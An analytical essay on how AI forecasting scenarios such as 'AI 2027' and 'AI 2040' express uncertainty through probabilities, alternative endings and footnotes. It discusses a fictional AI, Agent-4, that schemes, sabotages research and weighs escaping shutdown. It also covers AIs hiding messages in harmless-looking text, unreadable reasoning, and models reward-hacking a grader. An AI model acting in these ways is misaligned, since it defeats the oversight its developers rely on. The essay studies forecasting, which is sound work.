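Lifland raised a related problem on AXRP. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of some upheaval, such as a war over Taiwan, a financial crash or a drastic new law. In any given month nothing of the kind will probably happen. A writer who always chooses the likeliest event will therefore write 36 calm months in a row. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one upheaval in that time is

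1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%.

The calm story is still more likely than any other single story. It has a 33% chance, while a story with a single upheaval in, say, the 14th month has about a 1% chance. But the upheaval could come in any of 36 months, and those 36 stories have a combined chance of about 37%, so exactly one upheaval is a little more likely than none. In the earlier example with two branches, choosing the most likely step each time missed the most likely story. Here it produces the most likely story, but that story gives a poor idea of what to expect.

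Lifland said that the most likely story depends on the level of abstraction. Writers who pick the most likely events for each month get a story with no upheavals. If they instead ask how many upheavals to expect in three years, the most likely answer is one, and they then have to invent that upheaval. They could also sample, choosing each month's events at random in proportion to their probabilities. Lifland thinks his team tried to avoid writing too normal a story but probably didn't go far enough, and perhaps should have sampled more crazy events. But any particular upheaval they included would be very unlikely, and critics would single it out.

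A story without surprises also tends to reach its ending too early, because a breakthrough can save at most the time that remains, while a war or a ban could delay the work for decades. One defender of *AI 2027* compared its date to a project plan. A manager might estimate that a project will take six months, then write out steps that take only four, because the estimate includes a buffer for delays that no individual step contains. A step-by-step plan is easier for colleagues to check and criticize. The critic who had objected to the modal year was not satisfied, arguing that if *AI 2027* expected delays that would move the date to somewhere between 2028 and 2031, then those later dates are the expected outcome and 2027 assumes that nothing goes wrong.

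The critic is right about how to describe the date. A four-month plan doesn't mislead anyone who knows about the buffer, but a client who sees only the plan will expect delivery in four months.

### The probabilities beside *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues published their story with supplements on timelines, takeoff, computing power, security and the AI's goals. They based the story only partly on forecasts made beforehand. According to Lifland, they did the computing forecast early and used its results directly in the story. They also chose the AI's goals from an early list of hypotheses that grew into the supplement on goals. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mostly explain the authors' reasoning, although they also used the takeoff forecast to help decide how far apart to place the milestones. They used the timelines model to check the 2027 date rather than to generate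 it, and Kokotajlo has said that they would have rewritten the story if the model had persuaded them that 2027 was implausible.

The most detailed probabilities concern takeoff. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from the superhuman coder and estimates when AI will reach three further milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which does everything the best human AI researcher can do, but faster and in many copies. The second is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than any human at AI research. The third is superintelligence.

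| Milestone | Date in the story, if the company keeps racing | Median forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed to be March 2027 | – |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

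Kokotajlo and Lifland get these dates by estimating how long human researchers would need for each step without AI, and then how much AI would speed them up. Their median for the last step is 95 years of human work. They estimate that a superintelligent AI researcher would speed up progress 250 times, which would shorten those 95 years to between four and five months, close to the gap between the last two medians. But their 80% range for that step runs from 2.4 years of human work to a million. Even at 2,000 times human speed, their estimate for superintelligence itself, a million years of work would take 500 years. This is why the range for superintelligence extends past 2100 although the median is in early 2028.

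The first step, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, also has an unusual spread. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. Otherwise, they expect humans alone would need about four years for the step, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. With help from AI included, their median is 0.3 years and FutureSearch's is 0.55.

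The story itself gives a much simpler version. An expandable note just before January 2027 describes the progress over that year, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats all humans at all tasks, as "roughly our median guess", and adds that it could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. The progress would then take between about ten weeks, which fits the early end of the range in the table, and five years, which is far short of the late end. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives after 2100, more than 70 years after the superhuman coder. "Plausible" need not mean the same as an 80% range, but someone who reads only the note will think the authors much surer than they are that a takeoff, once it starts, will be over within a few years.

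The note also means that the story combines different kinds of choice. The year is Kokotajlo's modal year. The pace of takeoff is roughly the authors' median, though the racing ending reaches superintelligence four months earlier than the median in the table. The AI's goals are neither a modal nor a median forecast. Lifland recalled on AXRP that the authors gave these goals a chance of "maybe 10% or 20%", though he wasn't sure of the figure. The AI Futures Project's *AI Goals Forecast* sets out the alternatives. An AI might adopt the goals its developers wrote down, the goals they actually had in mind, or a distorted version of either. It might instead want whatever earned it high scores in training, or things that went along with high scores. The last group includes instrumentally convergent goals, such as resources and power, which help with almost any other aim. In the story, the AI comes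 to want these for their own sake.

The 10–20% chance applies only to the specific goals in the story. Several of the alternatives could also end badly, so the chance of misalignment is the sum over all the hypotheses that produce it. Someone who finds the story's goals unconvincing has reason to doubt its description of Agent-4, but not yet to think that Agent-4 would be safe.

### From one step to the whole story

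None of these figures is a probability for the story. To estimate one, a reader would have to multiply the chances of the steps, each given the ones before. Take only three of them, with some invented numbers. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a superhuman coder in 2027, as in the lopsided example above. If it arrives in March, suppose there is a 40% chance of superintelligence by December, which has to be below 50% because the median is in April 2028. Use 15%, the middle of Lifland's range, for the goals. The chance of all three is then

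0.20 × 0.40 × 0.15 = 1.2%.

This doesn't yet include the theft of Agent-2, the leaked memo, the committee vote or the deal between the American and Chinese AIs. The authors may still have made a sensible choice at each point.

The conditions also matter to a reader who wants only a date. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median of April 2028 for superintelligence assumes no increase in the computing power used for training and a superhuman coder in March 2027, which is earlier than Lifland thought likely. Adding the same 13 months to his own median for the coder, 2030, would probably give too early a date for superintelligence, because he thinks takeoff will probably be slower if the coder arrives later. An early arrival would mean that automating coding had taken less computing power and fewer new ideas than it might have, and the same would probably be true of the steps that follow.

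A forecast can also depend on whether people choose to slow AI down. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) clarified that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional on AI going as fast as is technically feasible. For example, if there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 on that condition, but a 20% chance that governments agree to delay it until 2040, the unconditional chance by the end of 2030 is only 40%. Readers who treat such a forecast as unconditional are assuming that nobody will succeed in slowing AI down.

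### The probabilities beside *AI 2040*

The same project has published many more probabilities about its second large scenario, in which governments do slow AI down. According to the AI Futures Project's launch post, without an agreement to slow down, superintelligence would have come "in 2030, to be precise". That date is part of the story. On the scenario's website, the project predicts only that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within the next 1 to 10 years. The date is inexact even within the story, since in the chapter where the United States keeps racing, by Hamamoto's account, AI automates coding in early 2030 and superintelligence follows in early 2031.

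The authors chose 2030 much as they had chosen 2027. Hamamoto explains that it was roughly Thomas Larsen's median when he, as lead author this time, and the others began work on the new scenario. They also wanted their scenarios to cover different parts of their uncertainty. This time Kokotajlo expects faster progress than the story describes. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with him on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, report that his median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. *AI 2027* was faster than its authors' medians when it came out, and *AI 2040* was slower than the median of at least one of its authors, so neither title is a reliable guide to what the group as a whole expects.

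Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors see a 5–20% chance that it or something like it will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, where one bullet in six chambers gives a chance of about 17%. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. Multiplying 5–20% by the remaining 85% gives a chance of about 4–17% that the world adopts something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe.

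Hamamoto reports a lower range of 3–15% from one of the scenario's supplements. The two ranges don't necessarily conflict, because "something like it" covers more possible agreements than Plan A as the supplement defines it. In the same supplement, Lifland compares Plan A with the other ways the United States might respond. The table gives his median estimates of how each plan would turn out if someone tried it from early 2029, next to the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

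| Plan | Chance that it happens (five authors) | If tried, chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover (Lifland) | If tried, chance of a great future (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown agreed with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI projects to gain time | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading company gives up some of its lead | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
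| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact estimates but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. This is reasonable because the ranking could hold even if the individual estimates were far off. If his 72% for Plan A were 15 points too high and his 25% for Plan D were 15 points too low, Plan A would still be ahead, 57% to 40%.

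The columns are easy to confuse, even for a close reader. Hamamoto wrote a long guide to the scenario, and its first version gave 42% as the team's estimated chance of success. He later corrected this, explaining that 42% is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future *if* governments attempt Plan A, and that the chance they attempt it is a separate 3–15%. Together, these numbers imply only about a 1–6% chance that the world attempts Plan A and gets a great future from it, so the mistake made the outlook seem more than six times better than they imply.

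Kokotajlo's 15% is also lower than the authors' estimates in the supplement. Hamamoto reports that they put the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover under Plan A at 70–81%, which leaves a 19–30% chance of a takeover. Kokotajlo may have had a better version of the plan in mind, or a narrower definition of catastrophe, so readers can't tell whether he had become more optimistic or was answering a different question.

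A range across authors can also hide where they disagree. Kokotajlo and his co-author Ryan Greenblatt nearly agree about how likely Plan D is, at 30% and 28%. But Kokotajlo gives only a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover under it, while Greenblatt gives 55%. Plan D therefore adds 27 percentage points to Kokotajlo's total chance of a takeover and about 13 to Greenblatt's. They share a story and its dates, but readers can't tell from the plot that Kokotajlo thinks a takeover by this route is about twice as likely as Greenblatt does.

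## Alternative endings and sets of scenarios

A story with one ending can't show that its authors think things might turn out differently. Authors can instead write several endings that split from a shared storyline at a branch point, or publish a set of separate stories. How much readers can learn from the alternatives depends on why the authors chose them and what they kept the same across them.

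### Race or slow down

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, working forward from the present without aiming for a particular outcome. They then took several drafts to write the more hopeful slowdown ending, starting from "roughly the same premises". Lifland explained on AXRP that for this second ending they assumed success and asked what it would look like. An ending written this way can describe the most likely route to success and still be unlikely, because success itself may be unlikely.

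Lifland also said the team wanted two endings to show which decisions separate success from failure. They worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were, and they hoped to appeal to a wider audience by taking both outcomes seriously.

The AI 2027 team spent a while trying to write an ending that would turn out well even if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but they couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. The storyline that the endings share probably made this harder. DeepCent is only two months behind at the time of the vote, so a year's pause by OpenBrain alone would give China the lead.

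The two endings follow from opposite votes, but in both, China's AI is misaligned and the United States and China make a deal. The main difference is whether the American AI is aligned. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI but has only a few months to test it. The new method works, though nobody could be confident that it had. The authors thought the race ending was more likely, and Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown ending than it should.

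The good outcome therefore needs both a vote to slow down and a technical success:

P(slowdown ending) = P(vote to slow down) × P(alignment works given that vote).

Two questions with two answers each give four combinations, and the authors wrote two of them.

| | American AI is misaligned | American AI is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps racing | Race ending | No ending |
| Company slows down | No ending | Slowdown ending |

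Later estimates put the benefit of slowing down below what a reader might infer from the two endings of *AI 2027* alone, in which racing kills everyone and slowing down saves them. *AI 2040* refers readers to the race ending for what follows an all-out race, and to the slowdown ending for what follows a brief pause by the leading company. By Hamamoto's account, Kokotajlo estimates a 10% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover after a race and about 30% after a brief pause, while Greenblatt estimates 55% and about 80%. These estimates come from different parts of the work, so the comparison is rough, but both men think a pause helps by about 20 to 25 percentage points. Kokotajlo and Larsen also think a brief pause will probably end in a takeover, and neither ending of *AI 2027* shows that.

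Some readers who share the authors' fears find the slowdown ending hard to believe. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, part of a series of personal views from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Max Harms calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario. Harms doubts that Trump or Xi would take misalignment so seriously. Harms expects that if one country stopped and went back to an older model, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere. Harms approves of writing "an exercise in hope" but thinks authors should label it as one. Lifland, however, says the team thought both outcomes plausible.

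Harms also objects to the shared storyline. *AI 2027* says that Agent-4 does nothing dramatic, such as trying to escape its datacenter, and asks why it would. Harms answers that the slowdown ending gives it a reason. Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027*, so it will know that a committee might shut it down and will prepare for that. If Harms is right, the slowdown ending makes the events before the vote less believable. Agent-4 might still wait if it thought trying to escape was riskier than the vote, but *AI 2027* would then need to explain why Agent-4 thought so.

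### The five plans in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* branches in 2029, after an election in which AI is the biggest issue. The website offers five buttons, one for each way the United States could respond. One button's label includes "ASI", which stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Plan | What happens | How fully the authors write it out |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Verified Slowdown" | The United States and China agree to slow down, inspect each other's datacenters and make AI research public. | Year by year to 2040, with over a dozen supplements |
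| B: "Fight China" | The president merges the main American labs into one project and sabotages China's to gain time. | A sketch that reaches 2031, when the president must hand over to the AIs or escalate toward war |
| C: "Burn the Lead" | The leading American company pauses for safety work, then resumes as its rivals catch up. | A sketch, then a referral to *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending |
| D: "Race to ASI" | The government regulates lightly, and companies automate AI research at nearly full speed. | A sketch with dates up to early 2031, then a referral to *AI 2027*'s race ending |
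| S: "Shut it all down" | The United States and China lead a global halt to more capable AI. | A sketch of how the halt takes hold |

The length of a branch doesn't show how likely the authors think it is. Plan A takes up most of the scenario because the authors recommend it. Hamamoto reports that all five authors who gave estimates think Plan D is the most likely, and none gives Plan A more than 15%. Plan D can be short because the same team had already described a race in detail.

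Plan S has no estimate of its own. Lifland counts it under "Other" when comparing the plans, although the authors are sympathetic to it and say it might be better than Plan A. They prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse into another race within about a decade, with less safety research done in the meantime. Lifland also includes two possibilities that have no button: Plan C+, which relies on domestic regulation, and a "Plan E", in which companies race while spending under 1% of their resources on safety.

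Having the reader pick one button in 2029 also makes the plans look mutually exclusive, when one could lead to another. Nate Soares, in a comment quoted by Zvi, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks that trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. A month after publishing the scenario, the AI Futures Project suggested that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and then expand it into international coordination, a route that would begin near Plan C+ and end near Plan A.

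Plan A could also go wrong after its adoption. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the authors' own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with their 3–15% for adoption, this gives

0.03 × 0.52 ≈ 2% to 0.15 × 0.52 ≈ 8%

for an agreement that governments adopt and that holds up for a decade. In the main story, it lasts from 2029 to 2040. The authors discuss other possibilities, such as aggressive cheating by China, but the story follows the branch in which the deal survives. Friedman objects that authors who want to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political change it needs. This is a stronger criticism of the stress test than of the recommendation. Assuming adoption still lets the authors test whether inspections would work, but it can't show them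 how to win over a president.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

CFG sorts its scenarios by how fast AI progresses and by whether one actor or several lead. These two variables give only four combinations, too few for five scenarios with two endings each. The researchers built the scenarios from a larger set of variables.

The Centre for Future Generations began with nine yes-or-no questions, according to its methodology. They include whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone knows how to align AI that is too capable for humans to check, whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of China's, and whether at least 20 countries or regions agree to restrict the most powerful models. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

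The researchers then discarded combinations that they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, looking at two or three answers at a time. They give four examples:

- They left out an arms race without automated AI research, because they thought governments would not then treat AI as a national security priority.
- They left out unsolved alignment without automated AI research, because alignment matters less when AI is less capable.
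- They assumed that one developer can't be a year ahead of everyone while America's lead over China is narrow, unless a treaty coordinates development.
- They left out powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policymakers.

Applied literally, the first two rules leave 5 of the 8 ways to answer the three questions they involve. The third rule leaves 7 of 8, and the fourth leaves 3 of 4. The ninth question, whether AI agents become economically useful, can still go either way, so the number left is

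5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

The researchers grouped the remaining combinations into ten main narratives because they thought more would overwhelm readers. The exclusions had more than halved the number of combinations, and the grouping then cut it by a factor of about 20. Most of the narrowing therefore came from deciding which differences would matter to policymakers rather than from deciding what could happen.

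The five published scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The researchers assume that the computing power used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, with the other three in between. They also list each scenario's baseline assumptions.

Plateau shows how the endings work. AI gets better at narrow tasks, but a shortage of good training data holds it back. At the start of 2027, FrontierAI, a fictional company, makes a last attempt at a breakthrough with a training run using five times more computing power than any public model has needed. The endings diverge when the run finishes in mid-2027. In A Bright Winter, the new model is only slightly better. AI shares crash, but people keep using cheap, helpful AI tools. In Decentralised Mayhem, the model works. A rival releases a similar one for anyone to download,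 researchers break its safeguards in December 2027, and criminals use the altered versions for a wave of cyberattacks.

The branch point here is the result of an experimental training run, whereas in *AI 2027* it is a vote. A policymaker can try to influence a vote, but can only prepare for either result of the training run. The second ending also fits poorly with the scenario's assumptions, which include a hard limit on what AI can do and persistent trouble with long tasks. The first ending is therefore more useful for planning for a lasting plateau.

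Some of the paired endings came from disagreements or late changes. The researchers first assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but experts who reviewed the draft suggested that the great powers might settle into a long standoff, so the researchers wrote both endings. They added an updated ending to Take-off after competitive Chinese models such as DeepSeek made a world with many leading developers seem more plausible.

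The Centre for Future Generations gave none of its ten endings a probability. It wanted policymakers to consider each possibility and the decisions leading to it, rather than focus on which was most likely. The full report, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), describes the aim as informing decisions under deep uncertainty. Policymakers can do without probabilities if they want a policy that works in all ten futures, but they need them to choose between preparing for cyberattacks and preparing for a war, unless one danger is so much worse that its probability hardly matters.

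The researchers gave no probabilities for the endings, and readers cannot infer them from the number of endings. Splitting Arms Race into a war and a standoff describes an arms race more fully but does not make one more likely. The researchers also reused the same opening text in some scenarios, up to the event that sets each one apart. Repeating these early events does not add independent evidence that they will happen.

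CFG makes one judgment about likelihood in its key takeaways, calling non-disruptive AI scenarios "unlikely". It argues that even today's AI could transform work and culture if enough people used it. That argument may be right, but the fact that none of the ten endings is uneventful doesn't support it, because the researchers chose the endings for variety and policy relevance as well as plausibility.

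### What the shared storyline leaves out

Alternative endings express uncertainty only about what happens after the branch point. As an invented example, suppose a shared storyline has a 20% chance of happening. If it does, there is a 70% chance of a race and a takeover, and a 30% chance of a slowdown and a good outcome.

| Future | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storyline, then race and takeover | 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.14 |
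| Shared storyline, then slowdown and good outcome | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Anything else | 1 − 0.2 | 0.80 |

The authors could truthfully say that the race ending is more than twice as likely as the slowdown ending. A reader who heard only "70%" might think that takeover was probable, although the story's path to it has a 14% chance. The total chance of takeover could be anywhere from 14% to 94%, depending on what happens in the 80% of futures the authors don't describe.

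Even ten endings after the same branch point could cover a total probability of at most 0.2. To cover more futures, the authors would have to branch earlier, before the events that make the shared storyline unlikely. If the chance of reaching that earlier branch point were 0.6, the endings could together cover up to 0.6. But the authors would then have to write the takeoff several times, at different speeds or with different causes, which is much more work than writing two versions of the last chapter.

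*AI 2027* branches late, so both endings assume that AI automates coding in early 2027, that China steals Agent-2, that a takeoff begins that year and that Agent-4 is misaligned. Lifland's worry about looking too confident was sensible, and the second ending does show doubt about whether humanity survives, but not about the year takeoff begins. In November 2025, seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their introduction "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built.

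Futures that a scenario leaves out matter for planning as well as for estimating probabilities. Neither ending of *AI 2027* helps people plan for a future in which AI develops slowly. MIRI's essay has a section on the "decent chance" that the world has decades left, and Harms argues that some planning should go to such futures, where people would have to deal with climate change and geopolitical stability without superintelligent help.

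The five branches of *AI 2040* also share a storyline. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that the authors assume America's leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, including the idea that AI policy is inseparable from competition with China. The commenter thinks politicians see these as separate issues. If so, the president might never face the choice among the five plans, and the authors' estimates for the plans would matter less than the chance of reaching it.

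CFG has less of this problem because its scenarios differ in the speed of progress as well as in their endings. For example, either Plateau or Take-off must be right about whether AI research speeds up dramatically, whereas both endings of *AI 2027* can be wrong about 2027. Each pair of endings in CFG still depends on a shared storyline, and CFG gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell how much of the future the ten endings cover.

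### Even odds and missing options

Two endings of similar standing can look like a coin toss. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 in both endings, so one person changing sides would produce a tie. The narrow margin makes the vote dramatic, but it describes the committee's division and not the authors' odds. Lifland gave no figure for either ending on AXRP, and a reader who knows only that the race is likelier can't tell 55% from 95%. (Experiments that show people several scenarios at once test whether alternatives improve their estimates.)

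Readers may also assume that the endings are the only possibilities. The AI Futures Project encourages this in the introduction to *AI 2040* by saying that in *AI 2027* it predicted the race to superhuman AI would result in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". This presents the two endings of *AI 2027* as if they covered every outcome. It also describes the slowdown ending, which the team wrote as the more hopeful one, as a disaster.

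Lifland himself gives a 10% chance of a great future under Plan D, but neither ending of *AI 2027* describes how a race could produce one. A reader could also imagine other endings, such as a takeoff that stalls halfway or a war that destroys the datacenters before anyone wins.

### When readers take a hopeful ending for a forecast

A hopeful ending can show what success would require, but readers can easily mistake it for a prediction. Zvi calls *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending "a hail mary pass" (a desperate last attempt), in which the authors make things turn out well to show that it is possible in theory. He reports that critics wanted a practical path forward from *AI 2027* and did not find one. The authors had said that the scenario was not a recommendation, and they did not think the slowdown ending was the most likely outcome.

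Plan A is more hopeful and much longer. The AI Futures Project's link preview describes it as "a detailed forecast and recommendation", so some people will see the word "forecast" before any disclaimer. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, objected that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which the authors included for realism. Zvi says many other people had the same difficulty. Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the two.

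Some details are neither goals nor forecasts. In the story, superintelligence arrives soon after humans hand some control to trusted AIs in 2040. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that this timing is "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure of safety, people should let them wait. The date in the scenario's title is therefore not necessarily one its authors predict or recommend. Ngo suggested removing all the dates. Zvi disagreed, arguing that a story like this needs them and that critics would have mocked it for leaving them out.

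The opposite mistake is to dismiss a plan because it seems unlikely to succeed. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi quotes, first thought Plan A was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that the problem was very hard and that Plan A was the best plan available. His initial sense that success was unlikely was accurate as a forecast, and Kokotajlo shares it. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduced, Kokotajlo said that alignment could probably be solved if governments carried out Plan A really well, but that his overall view was "no, we are not going to solve these problems in time".

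## Notes, listed assumptions and stated points of failure

Authors can use a note to express doubt about any sentence, including one in the shared storyline, which an alternative ending can't do. They can therefore write the main text as if they knew what would happen, and admit in a note that a particular event might not happen. The story stays readable, and readers can see how sure the authors are of that event, not just of the future in general.

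*AI 2027* has numbered footnotes and expandable notes that can be several paragraphs long. *AI 2040* also has footnotes, but much of its reasoning is in separate supplements. CFG gives each of its scenarios a list of assumptions.

### Why the authors are less sure after 2026

AI 2027 has an expandable note between its chapters for late 2026 and January 2027 that marks where the forecast becomes less reliable. The AI Futures Project explains there that later events are further away and that its forecasting method changes. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research so much that the forecasters had to adjust the trends upward, and they consider this feedback "inherently much less predictable". In the story, AI makes research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 50 times as fast by September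 2027.

When progress in research speeds up further research, a small disagreement between forecasters grows quickly. Suppose one forecaster thinks the pace of research will rise by 10% a month and another thinks 20%. After a year, the first expects research to be 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 times as fast as it was at the start, and the second expects 1.2¹² ≈ 8.9 times. If the pace were constant and the two disagreed about it by 10%, their forecasts of total progress would differ by only 10% after a year.

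The note gives readers a reason to trust the early chapters more than the later ones. But the only alternative it mentions is a faster or slower pace, and the story becomes no vaguer afterwards. Two chapters later, another expandable note describes how China steals Agent-2. With an insider's login, the thieves copy the model in 25 pieces of 100 gigabytes, each from a different server, and finish in under two hours. These figures help to show that someone could move such a large file quickly, but they aren't evidence that China would try in February 2027 or that it would succeed.

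### Reasoning that humans cannot read

The note on "neuralese" in the March 2027 chapter gives much more detail about alternatives. Today's language models reason by writing out their thoughts as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a model chooses from about 100,000 tokens, each one carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits, roughly as much information as a single number inside the model. A model using neuralese would instead pass thousands of its internal numbers back to itself at each step, which *AI 2027* says could transmit over 1,000 times more information. People could not read these thoughts, so they would have to ask the model for a translation or study its internals with limited tools.

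AI 2027 explains why models might not come to reason in neuralese. As far as its authors knew in April 2025, no leading company had used the method in its best models. They guessed that the gain was too small to justify the cost, since a model that reasons in neuralese can't learn to predict many tokens at once and so takes longer to train. They forecast that research would reduce the cost and increase the gain by April 2027.

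They also name two substitutes that would have a similar effect on the plot. Companies might train models to think in an efficient artificial language, or they might train the models' English reasoning to look good. In the second case, AIs could learn to pass each other hidden messages in harmless-looking text. The authors concede that the first AIs to automate AI research may still reason in mostly honest English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

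The plot therefore needs reasoning that people can't read or can't trust, but it doesn't need neuralese. If the three routes are mutually exclusive,

P(unreadable or misleading reasoning) = P(neuralese) + P(artificial language) + P(misleading English).

If the three possibilities had invented chances of 25%, 10% and 25%, they would total 60%, leaving a 40% chance of the more optimistic story. Doubt about neuralese in particular is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the plot. The scenario gives no probabilities for them, so readers learn which way the story would change but not how likely the change is.

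A later note contains a real example of the optimistic case. OpenAI researchers caught models cheating the system that graded them in one training run, partly because the models' written reasoning included the words "let's hack". In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gets readable reasoning back only in the slowdown ending. Companies in *AI 2040* keep it throughout because the deal removes the pressure to switch to anything faster, as Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*.

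### What the footnotes do

Kokotajlo also posted the first half of *AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong. The AI Futures Project's version there has 86 numbered footnotes to the story, one of them blank. The table sorts the other 85 by their main purpose. Some serve more than one, and another reader might sort a dozen differently.

| Main purpose | Number | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Support a claim with a source, calculation or reason | 31 | A RAND report on protecting AI models from theft; the sum behind $4 billion a year for human labor (20,000 workers × 2,000 hours × $100) |
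| Add detail to the story | 28 | The 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 officials who know about Agent-2; the 5% of OpenBrain's staff who work on security |
| Offer an alternative or admit a doubt | 12 | Agent-4 might try to escape; nobody might notice its scheming |
| Explain a term | 11 | What "gain power" means for an AI; how computing power is measured |
| Give a forecast figure | 3 | Scores of 65% on a test of computer use and 85% on a test of coding, both for mid-2025 |

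None of the 85 footnotes gives a probability. The closest wording is "quite plausible" or "very plausible". The three forecast figures are all benchmark scores for 2026 or earlier.

Footnotes that support a claim or add detail outnumber those that offer alternatives by 59 to 12. A source or calculation makes the story more credible, perhaps rightly, because a reader can check it. But a footnote that supports one claim can make others seem supported too. The RAND report is a good source on how hard it is to protect a model, but whether China steals one in a particular month also depends on decisions by spies and politicians that no report can settle. Added detail can also make the story feel better researched. Footnotes that offer alternatives instead lower confidence in specific events.

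The authors express doubt more often in the later part of the story, which they are less sure about. Before 2027, 3 of 34 footnotes offer an alternative or admit a doubt, compared with 9 of 51 from January 2027 on, which is twice the share. The share that adds detail stays at about a third, so they invent detail as freely in the later part as in the earlier one.

Many of the doubts are minor. One footnote lists several possible motives for a spy at OpenBrain. In another, the US president's top priority will be an unnamed crisis, perhaps a war in the Middle East or trouble over Taiwan. Lifland later thought the story should have included more upheaval of this kind. Only 5 of the 12 doubts could change how the story ends, and all 5 are in the chapter for September 2027.

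The most important footnote in AI 2027 concerns the discovery that Agent-4 is sabotaging research. The main text says "It gets caught", but the footnote calls it "very plausible that such scheming would not be caught", because Agent-4 is already better than people at this kind of work and it is unclear how hard the company would look. If nobody catches Agent-4, there is no memo for a whistleblower to leak and probably no committee vote. The story might therefore never reach the point where its two endings split, and a reader who knows only the endings would not learn this.

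In another footnote, the authors answer in advance Max Harms's objection that Agent-4 would try to escape before a committee could shut it down. They argue that escaping would probably do Agent-4 more harm than good, since people would eventually notice, but give three reasons they could be wrong. Agent-4 might find it hard to build a successor that shares its goals. Getting caught might not matter much, because a company in a race could fix the problem hastily and badly. Copies outside the datacenter could also act faster because they wouldn't have to wait for human approval.

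The other three footnotes are harder to find because they are attached to text inside expandable notes. In one of these notes, AI 2027 says that Agent-4 cares about people's preferences about as much as most people care about insects' preferences. The footnote adds that "we are uncertain about this particular thing too", and that Agent-3, at least, could quite plausibly care about humans to some extent. This doubt matters a great deal because nearly everyone dies in one of the story's endings.

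### What Plan A assumes and how the deal could fail

The AI Futures Project published 17 supplements to *AI 2040*, including "Plan A Assumptions", on the scenario's premises, and "Deal Decline", on the possible breakdown of the agreement between the United States and China. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the project invites others to write scenarios that change anything in the assumptions supplement. The list of assumptions is more useful than a disclaimer because a critic can change one and work out what happens.

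The table lists the main assumptions, with published estimates and what the plan relies on if each assumption fails. Hamamoto and Friedman report the authors' own figures for adoption and for the deal's survival.

| Assumption | How likely it is | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The US government adopts the plan | 3–15% | Plans B, C, D and S |
| China agrees | "Plausible", by Alexander's account | Plans B, C and D, which don't need China's consent |
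| Inspectors find nearly all AI chips | An estimated 98.5% of existing chips | A secret project using the rest would need over a decade |
| The deal lasts | About a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years | Each side can destroy the other's computing power |
| Researchers solve alignment in time | "Probably solvable with enough time" | Secure datacenters that AIs of top-human ability can't escape |
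| Nobody finds a way to build superintelligence with little computing power | No figure in Alexander's account | Limits on algorithmic progress |
| AI advice leads voters and officials to choose well | No figure in Alexander's account | None in Alexander's account |

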